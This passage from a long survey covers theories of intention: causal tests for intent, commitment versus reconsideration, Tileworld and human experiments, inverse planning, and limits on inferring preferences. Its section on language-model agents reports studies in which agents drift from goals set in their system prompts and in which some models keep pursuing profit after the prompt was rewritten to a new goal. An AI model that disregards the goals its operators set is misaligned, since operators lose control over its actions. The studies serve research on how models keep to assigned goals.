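The two rows are the same, and would be for any other policy, because every policy leads to pain exactly as often as it leads to a filling. The method therefore gives equally strong evidence that the patient intends the pain and that she intends the filling. Changing the thresholds or adding more scenarios in which the two go together wouldn't help. Neither would adding her beliefs, because they agree with the model. The model lacks her reason for going to the dentist.

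Even if pain and filling can each occur without the other, the quotient may still be misleading. Suppose the patient could also hurt herself for certain by hitting her thumb with a hammer. The highest probability of pain is then 1, and her quotient for pain falls only to 0.9, well above the threshold of 0.75. A painkiller is a better test. If she instead takes one that reduces her probability of pain to 0.1, her quotient for pain is about 0.11, while her quotient for the filling is still 1. But this test requires an action that prevents the side effect without affecting the aim, and in many cases no such action exists.

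### If it would have hurt anyway

Another approach is to ask what the agent would have done if the outcome hadn't depended on her. The patient would stay at home if her tooth were going to be filled whether or not she went, but she would still go if it were going to hurt either way. So she went to get the filling and not to feel the pain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this precise with causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine how some variables depend on others. To ask what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one replaces its equation with that value and leaves the other equations alone. The agent has probabilities over such models, and she assigns a utility to every way things could turn out. When she does a, she intends to affect a set of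 variables O if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with the variables in O′ set to the values they would have under a), for some alternative a′
- no smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

EU stands for expected utility, and the alternatives come from a reference set that the modeller chooses. Suppose the patient values the filling at 10, the pain at −4 and the trip to the dentist at −1, and for simplicity that the dentist never cancels. The only alternative is to stay at home:

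| | Filling | Pain | Trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She goes | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She stays at home but gets the filling anyway | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| She stays at home but it hurts anyway | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The third row includes the pain because the filling causes it. That row's total of 6 is more than the 5 she gets by going, so she intends the filling. The total in the last row is less than 5, so she doesn't intend the pain. Setting both variables would also give 6, but the second condition excludes the larger set because the filling is enough by itself.

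The definition includes the larger set to handle agents who have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other. He loses his reason to plant it only if both would die without it, so he intends both deaths.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) adopt the same idea and illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. They also revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step, which picks out the outcome an agent intends from a variable's possible values.

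Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended outcome as the best one that the agent thinks possible. This works for a surgeon who operates on a dying patient and intends a cure, not the death that follows. But Ward and colleagues describe a program that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The best outcome for the program is that the user falls asleep with the video running, but the program can't make the user fall asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the viewing only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in particular circumstances, and keep the set of circumstances as small as possible. They prove that, under their definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own causal model.

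Unlike Proposition 2, the causal test also separates means from side effects. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that has to get beans and operate an espresso machine to fetch a coffee. If somebody else were certain to get the beans, the robot could skip that step, so it intends to get them. If the patient's tooth would be drilled and then filled even if she missed the appointment, she could stay at home, so she intends the drilling.

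### How the verdict depends on the model

Whether a foreseen effect counts as intended depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable stands for both, the agent intends his death. They think the second model is appropriate for somebody who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

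The same could happen at the dentist's if the modeller treats "a painful filling" as a single variable because the patient has never known any other kind. She then intends a painful filling. With two variables, the test considers a case in which she stays at home and it hurts anyway, which she is certain can't happen. So the verdict in the causal account also depends on a situation she thinks impossible, much like Rao and Georgeff's painless filling. But the causal account has a rule for constructing that situation, and her own values determine the result, whereas I₂ had no comparable justification.

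What an agent intends also depends on the reference set, the alternative actions with which her choice is compared. If the alternative is staying at home, the patient intends the filling, but if it is going to a more expensive dentist who would have done the same work, she intends only to save money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence and suggest that the set include the default action and whatever action society regards as the moral one.

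A harder case for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is a student who studies to get good grades, which will in turn get her a job. She values the grades and the job equally, and either would be reason enough to study. She wouldn't study if she were sure of the grades, because the job would follow, but she would still study for the grades if she were sure only of the job. The smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would stop her studying therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable to the model for her sense of accomplishment. Ward and colleagues also require a smallest set, so their definition gives the same result without that variable.

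### What an observer needs to know

To apply these definitions directly, an observer needs to know the agent's causal beliefs, probabilities and utilities. The observer can ask a patient about these, but a trained program may have nothing that corresponds to them. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every such change and departs from an alternative only when doing so makes it strictly better off.

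One of Ward and colleagues' examples is CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for a nearby coin, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They concede that it isn't feasible to check every set of outcomes, as the definition requires.

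The test can give the wrong answer when the change affects more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, but they can't tell which from its behaviour.

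The causal test could help with the reckless driver in Cano Córdoba and colleagues' study, for whom the intention-quotient was inconclusive. If the pedestrian were going to be hit whatever the car did, the hostile driver would have no further reason to drive at her, while the reckless one would drive home as before. But the drivers in the study are already trained policies, which can't respond to a guarantee that isn't part of the state. An investigator would have to retrain them under the new conditions or have access to the program that produced them. The intention-quotient requires only the policy and a model of the street.

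### Deciding to bear a cost

The causal definitions assume that an agent doesn't intend what she doesn't act for. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, examines an argument against this assumption. Suppose the patient has put off her visit for weeks because she dreads the drill. She finally weighs the pain against the state of her tooth and decides to go. The argument has two premises:

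- If a fully rational agent considers an important side effect in deliberating and then decides to act, she decides to bring about the side effect too.
- An agent intends whatever she decides to do.

It follows that the patient intends the pain if she is fully rational. She need not intend side effects that played no part in her deliberation, such as the noise of the drill reaching the waiting room.

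Rozeboom defends the first premise with the example of a father who can't both go to a job interview and pick up his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving his child at school as something he merely predicts. He hasn't fully settled what to do, because he hasn't accepted the cost that made him hesitate. Believing there will be a cost isn't the same as accepting it. If it were, discovering a new cost after a decision could never reopen the question, because the agent would accept the cost as soon as he discovered it.

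Gilbert Harman rejects this premise. He thinks decisions should be as simple as possible to save mental effort, and that an agent can keep track of side effects in her beliefs. Rozeboom replies that a decision which leaves out the drawbacks doesn't properly conclude the deliberation. Like Bratman, he rejects the second premise instead. A decision ends the patient's hesitation, so it has to cover the pain she was hesitating about. But an intention guides what she thinks and does afterwards, and her willingness to be hurt doesn't lead her to look for ways to be hurt. Rozeboom accepts that people do intentionally whatever they knowingly tolerate. The patient then undergoes the pain intentionally without intending it, just as Bratman's traveller could catch a flight intentionally without having intended to take that particular flight.

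This seems the best account of her, and it reveals an assumption in Rao and Georgeff's derivation from decision trees. They treat the agent as intending everything on the best course of action, including its side effects, which amounts to accepting the second premise. Decision and intention can differ in their model only if the modeller adds the painless worlds.

For some purposes it may not matter whether the patient intends the pain. Ward and colleagues point out that their definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, so a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends the deaths of those on board. By this standard, the more firmly the patient believes that the pain will follow, the stronger the case that she intends it, whereas Rao and Georgeff wanted her not to have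 to intend it however firm her belief. Bob would be answerable for Alice's car, but the reckless driver would have indirect intent only if it was almost certain to hit the pedestrian.

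## Whether commitment differs from choosing afresh

If an agent could always work out the best available action, it is not obvious why she would also need intentions. She could choose again at every moment and do whatever then looked best, which is how decision theorists usually describe rational action. Bratman, like Rao and Georgeff, thinks that an earlier decision should also affect what she does, even when nothing else in her situation favours the action she decided on. The dispute is about both how agents should behave and how they do behave.

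### Two equal prizes and a push

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor twenty steps long, with a prize at each end. The prizes are equally good and she can have only one. She sets off to the left, but a gust of wind carries her back to one step right of the middle. The left-hand prize is now eleven steps away and the right-hand one nine. If she chooses afresh, she goes right. If she is committed to the left-hand prize, she may carry on to the left, although this takes two more steps.

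Her behaviour before the gust doesn't show which kind of agent she is. Once she has taken a step to the left, the left-hand prize is nearer, so she would keep going left even if she chose afresh. Most gusts wouldn't show it either. If one carried her from five steps away to seven, both kinds of agent would still go left. Only a gust that carries her back to the middle or beyond could show the difference. At the exact middle, an agent who chooses afresh could go either way, while a committed one goes left.

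A committed agent doesn't always have to go left. A single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's sense must, because she can still reach the prize, but an open-minded one can change her goal. Bratman would ask whether reconsidering was worthwhile, and in an empty corridor with both prizes in view, it might well be.

### Policies without memory

The simplest policies in a Markov decision process (MDP) depend only on the current state. Suppose the state is the agent's position, from 0 at the left-hand prize to 20 at the right-hand one. She can arrive at position 11 because she chose the left-hand prize and the wind blew her back, or because she chose the right-hand prize and walked there. A committed agent goes left in the first case and right in the second, but a policy that depends only on position gives the same action, or the same probabilities of each action, in both.

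To represent her commitment, we have to add her earlier choice to the state:

| Position | Stored target | If she chooses afresh | If she is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | either way | either way, and she stores the target |
| 9 | left | left | left |
| 10 | left | either way | left |
| 11 | left | right | left |
| 11 | right | right | right |

The committed agent's action again depends only on the current state, but the state now includes her decision. An investigator would have to find out that she stores a target before calculating her intention-quotient.

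This makes commitment possible but gives her no reason for it. If an agent in an MDP can observe the state, and the rewards and transitions depend only on the state and her action, at least one optimal policy uses no memory. Her target doesn't change the prizes or the distances, so consulting it can't help her, and after the gust it leaves her two steps worse off. Commitment can help only if the model leaves something out, such as the time it takes to choose or a friend waiting at one end of the corridor.

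In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff argue for beliefs, desires and intentions by asking what a system with limited time has to store. It must store beliefs because it can't sense its whole environment at once. It could in principle work out its desires anew whenever it needed them. But choosing takes time, so to avoid choosing again at every step, it has to keep a record of its last choice, and they call this record its intentions. On this argument, unlike Bratman's, a system that could choose instantly would not need intentions.

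### Minimalism about intention

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues that an intention for the future creates no rational requirements of its own. Any requirement that seems to come from it really comes from what the agent is already doing or from what she judges to be good. Suppose she judges that she ought to be in Paris in November, and she can get there only by buying a ticket in October. She has to buy the ticket because of this judgement, and also intending to go adds no further requirement.

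The difficult case for a minimalist is a choice between equals. Tenenbaum imagines deciding to take a vacation, finding several destinations equally good, and settling on Paris. A few days later, on payday, he buys a ticket that he can't return. Before he settles on Paris, he judges only that a vacation would be good. Once he has paid for the ticket, he has an ordinary reason to prefer Paris. In the days between, only his intention favours Paris over the other places. Four requirements might apply to him then, each with exceptions for special circumstances:

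- He should be disposed not to reconsider his intention.
- He should not abandon it without reconsidering.
- He should not abandon it merely because he has reconsidered.
- He should intend the means to it.

Tenenbaum argues that the second and third requirements have no good justification, and that without them the fourth is not a separate requirement on intentions for the future. He argues partly by comparison with belief. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant guilty and then suspends judgement without learning anything new. If the evidence allowed only one attitude, the juror was wrong either before or after, and we need no special rule against switching. If it allowed both, Tenenbaum thinks a rule against switching would be false.

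This seems right about a single change of mind. If somebody switches from Paris to Rome the day before payday, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. If he switches every day, he will never go anywhere, but a minimalist can explain this too. Tenenbaum treats projects as actions that extend over time, so a person who keeps switching fails to carry out the action of taking a vacation.

The first requirement remains, and it matters most to Rao and Georgeff. The usual defence, which Bratman gives, is that agents with limited time do better if they seldom reopen their decisions. Tenenbaum doubts that this defence succeeds, but the claim it depends on can be tested, at least for artificial agents.

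### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented a suitable test, a simulated robot in a simulated environment that changes unpredictably. An experimenter can adjust both the robot and the environment. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to manage deliberation to depend on the environment. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that an agent's success depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

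Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, made a similar comparison and added an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. In their Tileworld, holes appear and disappear on a grid, and the agent scores points by reaching them. Whenever it deliberates, it picks the nearest hole. They measured the agent's score as a proportion of the maximum possible score. Each run lasted 15,000 time steps. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and the planning time from 0 to 4 steps.

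Slow planning especially delays a cautious agent. If making a plan takes four time steps, the agent plans for four, moves one square and then plans again, so it needs fifty time steps to reach a hole ten squares away. A bold agent plans once and gets there in fourteen. In the experiments, the cautious agent's performance fell most as planning became slower.

When planning took no time, the bold agent still did better in slowly changing worlds, and the cautious one overtook it only at a rate of change of about 28. This is surprising, because an agent that evaluates its options correctly can't be worse off for reconsidering them at no cost. One possible explanation is that the benefit of reconsidering depends on the agent's rule for choosing, and these agents look only for the nearest hole and ignore what lies beyond it. A cautious agent may then keep changing direction for small gains and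 lose more than it saves.

The adaptive agent compares its distance from the hole it is heading for with a rough estimate of how close a new one might be. It reconsiders when

distance to its hole > average distance to a square ÷ number of new holes expected since it last deliberated

Suppose the average distance is 12 and the agent expects that three holes have appeared. The estimate is then 4, so the agent reconsiders if its hole is six squares away but carries on if it is three away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both others at every rate of change. As planning became slower, its score came close to the bold agent's, but it moved much less.

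As one would expect, the adaptive agent also became less committed when the world changed faster. More oddly, it became less committed when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen while the agent plans, so it needs to replan sooner. But their rule for Tileworld omits the penalty for planning time that their general model subtracts, so the agent cannot judge whether another plan would take too long to be worth making.

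These experiments don't settle the dispute in favour of commitment. Schut and Wooldridge took their method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's decision theory for agents with limited time, which treats deliberation as another action with an expected value. A decision theorist can say that the adaptive agent still chooses afresh at every moment, but between deliberating and carrying on. Yet the agent can't carry on without a stored plan, as Rao and Georgeff claimed. The results support the narrow claim that a limited agent does well to store its last choice and often act on it without reconsidering, though how often depends on the world it is in. The agent also has to know how fast that world changes, which Schut and Wooldridge told theirs in advance.

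An agent can also repair a plan by changing only the part that has failed. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) models when this is better than planning afresh and compares the model with earlier experiments. In one experiment, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66 per cent. In another, repair preserved 86 to 92 per cent of an itinerary and replanning 57 to 65 per cent. Replanning succeeded more often only when the disruption was compound and the strongest model did the replanning. If a traveller's husband has arranged his evening around her flight, he may not have to change anything if she repairs her plan.

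### People who keep to the farther goal

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, gave people almost exactly the choice between two equal prizes. Fifty students used arrow keys to move a hungry figure around a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants were equally far from the start, between eight and twelve steps away. The instructions were to reach either one in as few steps as possible, and did not mention intention or commitment. The students also knew that the figure had a 10 per cent chance of drifting off course at each step.

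In the tenth and last trial, the drift was deliberate: the program waited for the first move that brought the figure closer to one restaurant and further from the other, then pushed the figure one square in the opposite direction. The restaurant the student had chosen was now two steps further away than the other, but thirty-five of the fifty students still went to it. Cheng and colleagues also ran the trial fifty times with an MDP planner, which switched to the nearer restaurant every time.

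In the nine earlier trials, where the drift was random, people reached the restaurant they had first headed for 96 per cent of the time and the planner 92 per cent, so an observer would have had trouble telling them apart. When one of these drifts happened to leave the figure equally far from both restaurants, people kept to the first restaurant in 30 of 41 cases and the planner in 26 of 52.

The planner had no memory and faced no penalty for changing direction, so it was bound to switch after the push. Its score of 0 out of 50 confirms that the push made switching the better choice, but it doesn't show that every agent without intentions would switch. Cheng and colleagues' other two experiments are harder for a decision theorist to explain.

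In one of them, people came to a fork with two equally short paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other leaving both restaurants within easy reach. An agent who chooses afresh never has a reason to give up an option, and the planner took each path about equally often. But when people had walked four steps before reaching the fork, they took the path to a single restaurant 86 per cent of the time. In an online replication they did so 64 per cent of the time, and 34 per cent when the fork came at the start. People seem to have kept their options open until they had decided, and then closed them. The preference disappeared when Cheng and colleagues moved the restaurants so that both paths kept both within reach, so the shape of the fork can't explain it.

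The last experiment resembled the video game Pac-Man. Two targets were always on the screen, and whenever a player reached one, a new one appeared. If people plan ahead, they should already have settled on the remaining target before they see the new one. When both were equally far away, people chose the old target somewhat more often and set off towards it faster, after 353 milliseconds instead of 405. They chose the old target in 17 per cent of trials when it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new target in only 4 per cent when it was five steps further away than the old one. Going by the coefficients Cheng and colleagues report, the preference was small, equivalent to moving the old target a little less than one step closer.

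### Sunk costs, switching costs and habits

People can persist without having an intention in Bratman's sense. They may be reluctant to waste what they have already invested (the sunk-cost effect), find it tiring to switch, or simply repeat what they have just done. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, a 2025 review by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, considers how much of people's persistence such explanations can cover.

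Sunk costs don't fully explain why people stick with a goal. Holton and colleagues cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which adults and children chose one of two goals before learning what each would require. Most kept to their choice even when the other goal turned out to require less, although they had not yet invested anything in either. Sunk costs also explain the restaurant experiment poorly. Until the move that triggered the push, the students' steps had brought them closer to both restaurants, so they had little to lose by switching.

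The effort of switching is a better explanation. Suppose changing the target takes as much effort as walking three steps. After the gust in the corridor, reaching the left-hand prize takes 11 steps' worth of effort and reaching the right-hand one takes 9 + 3 = 12, so a planner that stores its target and only minimises effort also goes left. Holton and colleagues accept that this is part of the answer, but they point out that people change their means quite readily while keeping the same goal. A cook whose usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets may drive across town for some instead of making a curry. If she were only avoiding the effort of changing her plans, she would not make such an elaborate new one. Her trip also counts against habit as an explanation, because habit would take her to the usual shop.

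Habit could still explain some of the results in the restaurant experiment, because a student who has just pressed the left arrow can most easily press it again. In *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, Carruthers describes how an active motor plan suppresses competing ones, so that people tend to continue whatever they are doing. But he counts this as part of how intentions sustain themselves, not as a rival explanation. In the Pac-Man task, people preferred the old target even though they had not yet begun to move towards it, so a repeated key press can't explain their preference.

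Holton and colleagues give three reasons why stable goals might be useful. Such goals save mental effort, protect a decision from passing temptations, and supply motivation when the real benefits are remote. They illustrate the third reason with an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game has started they simply want to win. Winning has become rewarding in itself, and they may pursue it when it no longer serves the original purpose.

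These reasons point to different mechanisms. An agent who saves effort or resists temptation does not consider the alternatives, as Bratman's theory suggests. An agent whose goal has become rewarding considers them but gives her own goal extra weight. Sinhababu could describe this extra weight as a stronger desire, so this kind of persistence is no evidence for a third attitude. The two mechanisms can occur together. Carruthers thinks cognitive science needs an irreducible notion of intention, but he explains part of an intention's stability by the value people place on being steadfast and the bad feeling they get when they notice that an alternative would frustrate their goal.

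Some evidence suggests that people ignore the alternatives. In an experiment by Holton and her co-workers, people worked towards one goal while the values of all the goals kept changing. The most committed people were worst at reporting what they had seen about the other goals. People also responded more to a fall in the value of their own goal than to an equal rise in the value of another. Suppose two prizes are each worth 10, and the agent is heading for the left-hand one. If the left-hand prize falls to 7 or the right-hand prize rises to 13, the right-hand prize is better by 3. An agent who chooses afresh should switch equally readily in both cases, but people are more likely to switch when the left-hand prize falls.

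By itself, this difference doesn't prove that they ignore the alternatives, because people usually weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Their failure to report what they had seen is better evidence. The difference also fits Bratman's view that an agent should reconsider a plan more readily when news threatens it than when a slightly better option appears.

People may also persist for social reasons. In *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose that people acting alone still behave as though somebody were watching and needed to predict their actions. Cheng and his co-workers had found that people kept to the first restaurant more strongly when someone was watching. If the proposal is right, people may use commitment for coordination even when they are alone.

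Tenenbaum could accept all these findings, since he grants that intentions play a part in people's lives. He denies that a student who switches to the nearer restaurant has broken any rule of rationality. Nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise, because the students who switched were the ones who followed the instructions.

### Language models and assigned goals

Researchers have also begun to test whether agents built on language models keep to a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) placed four models in a simulated investment fund. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives first, set a goal such as making as much profit as possible. Over thirty simulated quarters, the model read news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but contained no direct instruction to change goals.

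They use "goal drift" for any departure from the assigned goal, and measure it by comparing the agent's investments with and without pressure. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the profit goal, and fell sharply when it told the agent to ignore everything else. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but all four agents drifted to some extent.

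In another version, the agents first had to pursue one goal as a means to their real goal and then switch back to the real one. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they kept pursuing the means afterwards. This resembles Sidgwick's players, who come to care about winning, although Arike and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal states. They found that the models became more prone to repeat patterns as their context grew longer, which would explain this behaviour even if the models had no attachment to the means.

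Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift over thirty quarters. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with the record of how it had already drifted. Several continued to drift. Some stated the right goal and bought the right stocks with new money, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests.

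Language-model agents of this kind use the text they read before each action as memory. This text includes their earlier choices, so they can behave like the agent with a stored target. But these models also continued another agent's decisions when given its record, whereas Bratman's traveller is bound by her own decision.

The tests measure obedience to an assigned goal, not commitment. The goal stays in the system prompt throughout, so an agent that read the prompt afresh at each step and chose the best investment for that goal would show no drift. An agent that did keep to an earlier choice could score badly. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for fifteen quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This counts as drift from the new goal,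 even though the models were persisting with the old one. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models had overlooked the change or chosen to disregard it.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tests goal commitment in people and language models with a task closer to the two prizes, in which the agent picks its own goal and a better one then becomes available. It measures persistence by an indifference point, which is higher when the agent is slower to switch. People averaged 3.17, GPT-5 4.55 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, which was too rarely to calculate a value. GPT-5 completed 36.7 goals on average, compared with 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini, so it may have persisted more than was good for its results, though the differences are small. As with people,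 a high indifference point could arise because the model has settled on a goal, because it treats switching as a drawback, or because it tends to repeat what it has already done.

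## What behaviour leaves undecided

In the restaurant experiment, the researchers told the students what to aim for and showed them the whole grid. An observer seldom knows this much about an agent's goals and beliefs. An agent's actions depend on what she believes, what she wants and how competently she plans. When the observer knows none of these, an error about one can hide an error about another.

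### One route, two explanations

Suppose that only one of two river crossings, the bridge or the ferry, is open this morning. A courier who wants to deliver her parcel will drive to the crossing she believes is open. A courier who wants to be held up, as an excuse for a free afternoon, will drive to the crossing she believes is shut.

| | She thinks only the ferry is running | She thinks only the bridge is open |
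|---|---|---|
| She wants to deliver the parcel | ferry landing | bridge |
| She wants to be held up | bridge | ferry landing |

The observer sees her drive to the landing. If he knows either what she believes or what she wants, he can infer the other from her route. If he knows neither, two explanations remain, and they differ in both what she believes and what she wants.

Bayes' rule shows how much he can still learn. The probability of an explanation after he has seen the route is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that route if the explanation is true:

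P(aim, belief | route) ∝ P(route | aim, belief) × P(aim, belief)

Suppose he starts out 90 per cent confident that the courier wants to deliver the parcel, and treats her aim and her belief as independent. After she drives to the landing, his confidence depends on what he thought she believed:

| Probability that she thinks the ferry is running | Probability, given her route, that she wants to deliver |
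|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, he cannot infer anything about her aim from the route. Incompetence could also explain the route. She may want to deliver the parcel and think the bridge is open, but have taken the wrong exit at a roundabout.

The courier's next move should help separate the two explanations, provided she responds sensibly to what she finds. If the ferry is running, a courier who wants to deliver will board it, and one who hoped to be held up will drive off. If it isn't running, the first will leave for the bridge and the second will wait.

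### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people infer goals from actions by roughly this kind of reasoning. The observer works out how an agent with each possible goal would plan, and then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the actions to the goal:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal)

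The middle term comes from a model of planning in a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent usually picks the best action for her goal but sometimes errs, less often when the mistake would be serious. The probability of each action is commonly set proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means she chooses the best action more reliably.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. Goal A is five steps away if she goes left and seven if she goes right, and the distances are reversed for goal B. If each step reduces utility by 1 and β is 1, an agent who wants A goes left with a probability of 0.88. If an observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely, he should assign A a probability of 0.88 after seeing her go left. If β is 0.2, that probability is 0.60, and if β is 0, he learns nothing about her goal from her choice. He needs an estimate of β, her competence, before he can infer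 her goal.

In the experiments, people watched a figure move through simple mazes with several possible goals and judged which one it was heading for. Models based on inverse planning predicted these judgements well, but no single assumption about goals suited every task. People sometimes judged as if the figure could change its goal on the way, and sometimes as if it had intermediate goals. A detour could result from a change of goal, an intermediate goal or bad planning.

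These results concern how people attribute goals, not whether they are right, because an animated figure has no goals. The mazes also avoided the courier's problem, because the figure could be assumed to know the layout. In 2017, the same three researchers and Julian Jara-Ettinger dropped this assumption. In one of their scenes, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. People infer that the student wanted food from a third truck, the Mexican one, and thought it might be behind the building. A single walk is enough to infer both the belief and the desire, but only if the student is reasonably sensible and wants lunch from one of the trucks.

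Programs that recognise intentions need similar assumptions. In *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022) mark certain states in advance as landmarks, such as a waypoint that leads to one exit of a building. Their program compares an agent's actions with the typical sequence leading to each landmark, then scales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. It does this even when the agent is heading somewhere not on the list, as long as its actions partly match these sequences. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, whose observer also has to propose the desires, warn that explaining an opaque and perhaps irrational agent can become anthropomorphism.

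### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

What can an observer infer if he assumes nothing about an agent's competence? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give him every other advantage. He knows the agent's surroundings and her entire policy, so he can already predict what she would do in every state. He wants to divide this policy into two parts:

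- a reward function R, which specifies how much she values each action in each state
- a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her skill, bias and error.

A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with an agent's policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. So the policy alone doesn't rule out any preferences.

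A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair, and argue that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and drives to the landing anyway |
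| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for everything else | She wants to make each turn of the wheel for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for everything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

Any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy. Each of these pairs contains little more than that, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than they are.

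Reversing both the desire and the planning in a sensible explanation also produces a rival explanation of almost the same length. A courier who wants to deliver parcels and plans well will do exactly the same things as one who wants *not* to deliver them and always chooses the worst plan for that goal, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and program length depends on the choice of programming language, but the problem of reversed preferences remains even if the conjecture is false.

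*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post on the result, compares it to a choice between two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could distinguish them, but either would work in practice. Similarly, an observer who only wants to predict where the courier will drive doesn't need to know her preferences. Someone who wants to help her does, because helping her deliver parcels would frustrate her if she were the courier who plans perfectly badly. An investigator who wants to blame her also needs to know them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues count it as evidence that a car intends a collision if the car nearly maximises the probability of one, but a car that was trying to avoid the pedestrian and was extremely bad at it could have the same policy.

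### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, rather than give up attributing preferences, an observer must make assumptions that he can't derive from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. The usual one is that the agent is rational apart from random errors, as in inverse planning. This works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who means to save money but overspends every Friday will look as if she prefers spending.

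A second approach assumes specific biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with specific failings, such as short-sighted planning. They also mention a more flexible method that starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit an agent who errs systematically. This method still needs a starting point close to rationality, which helps to exclude the perfectly bad planner.

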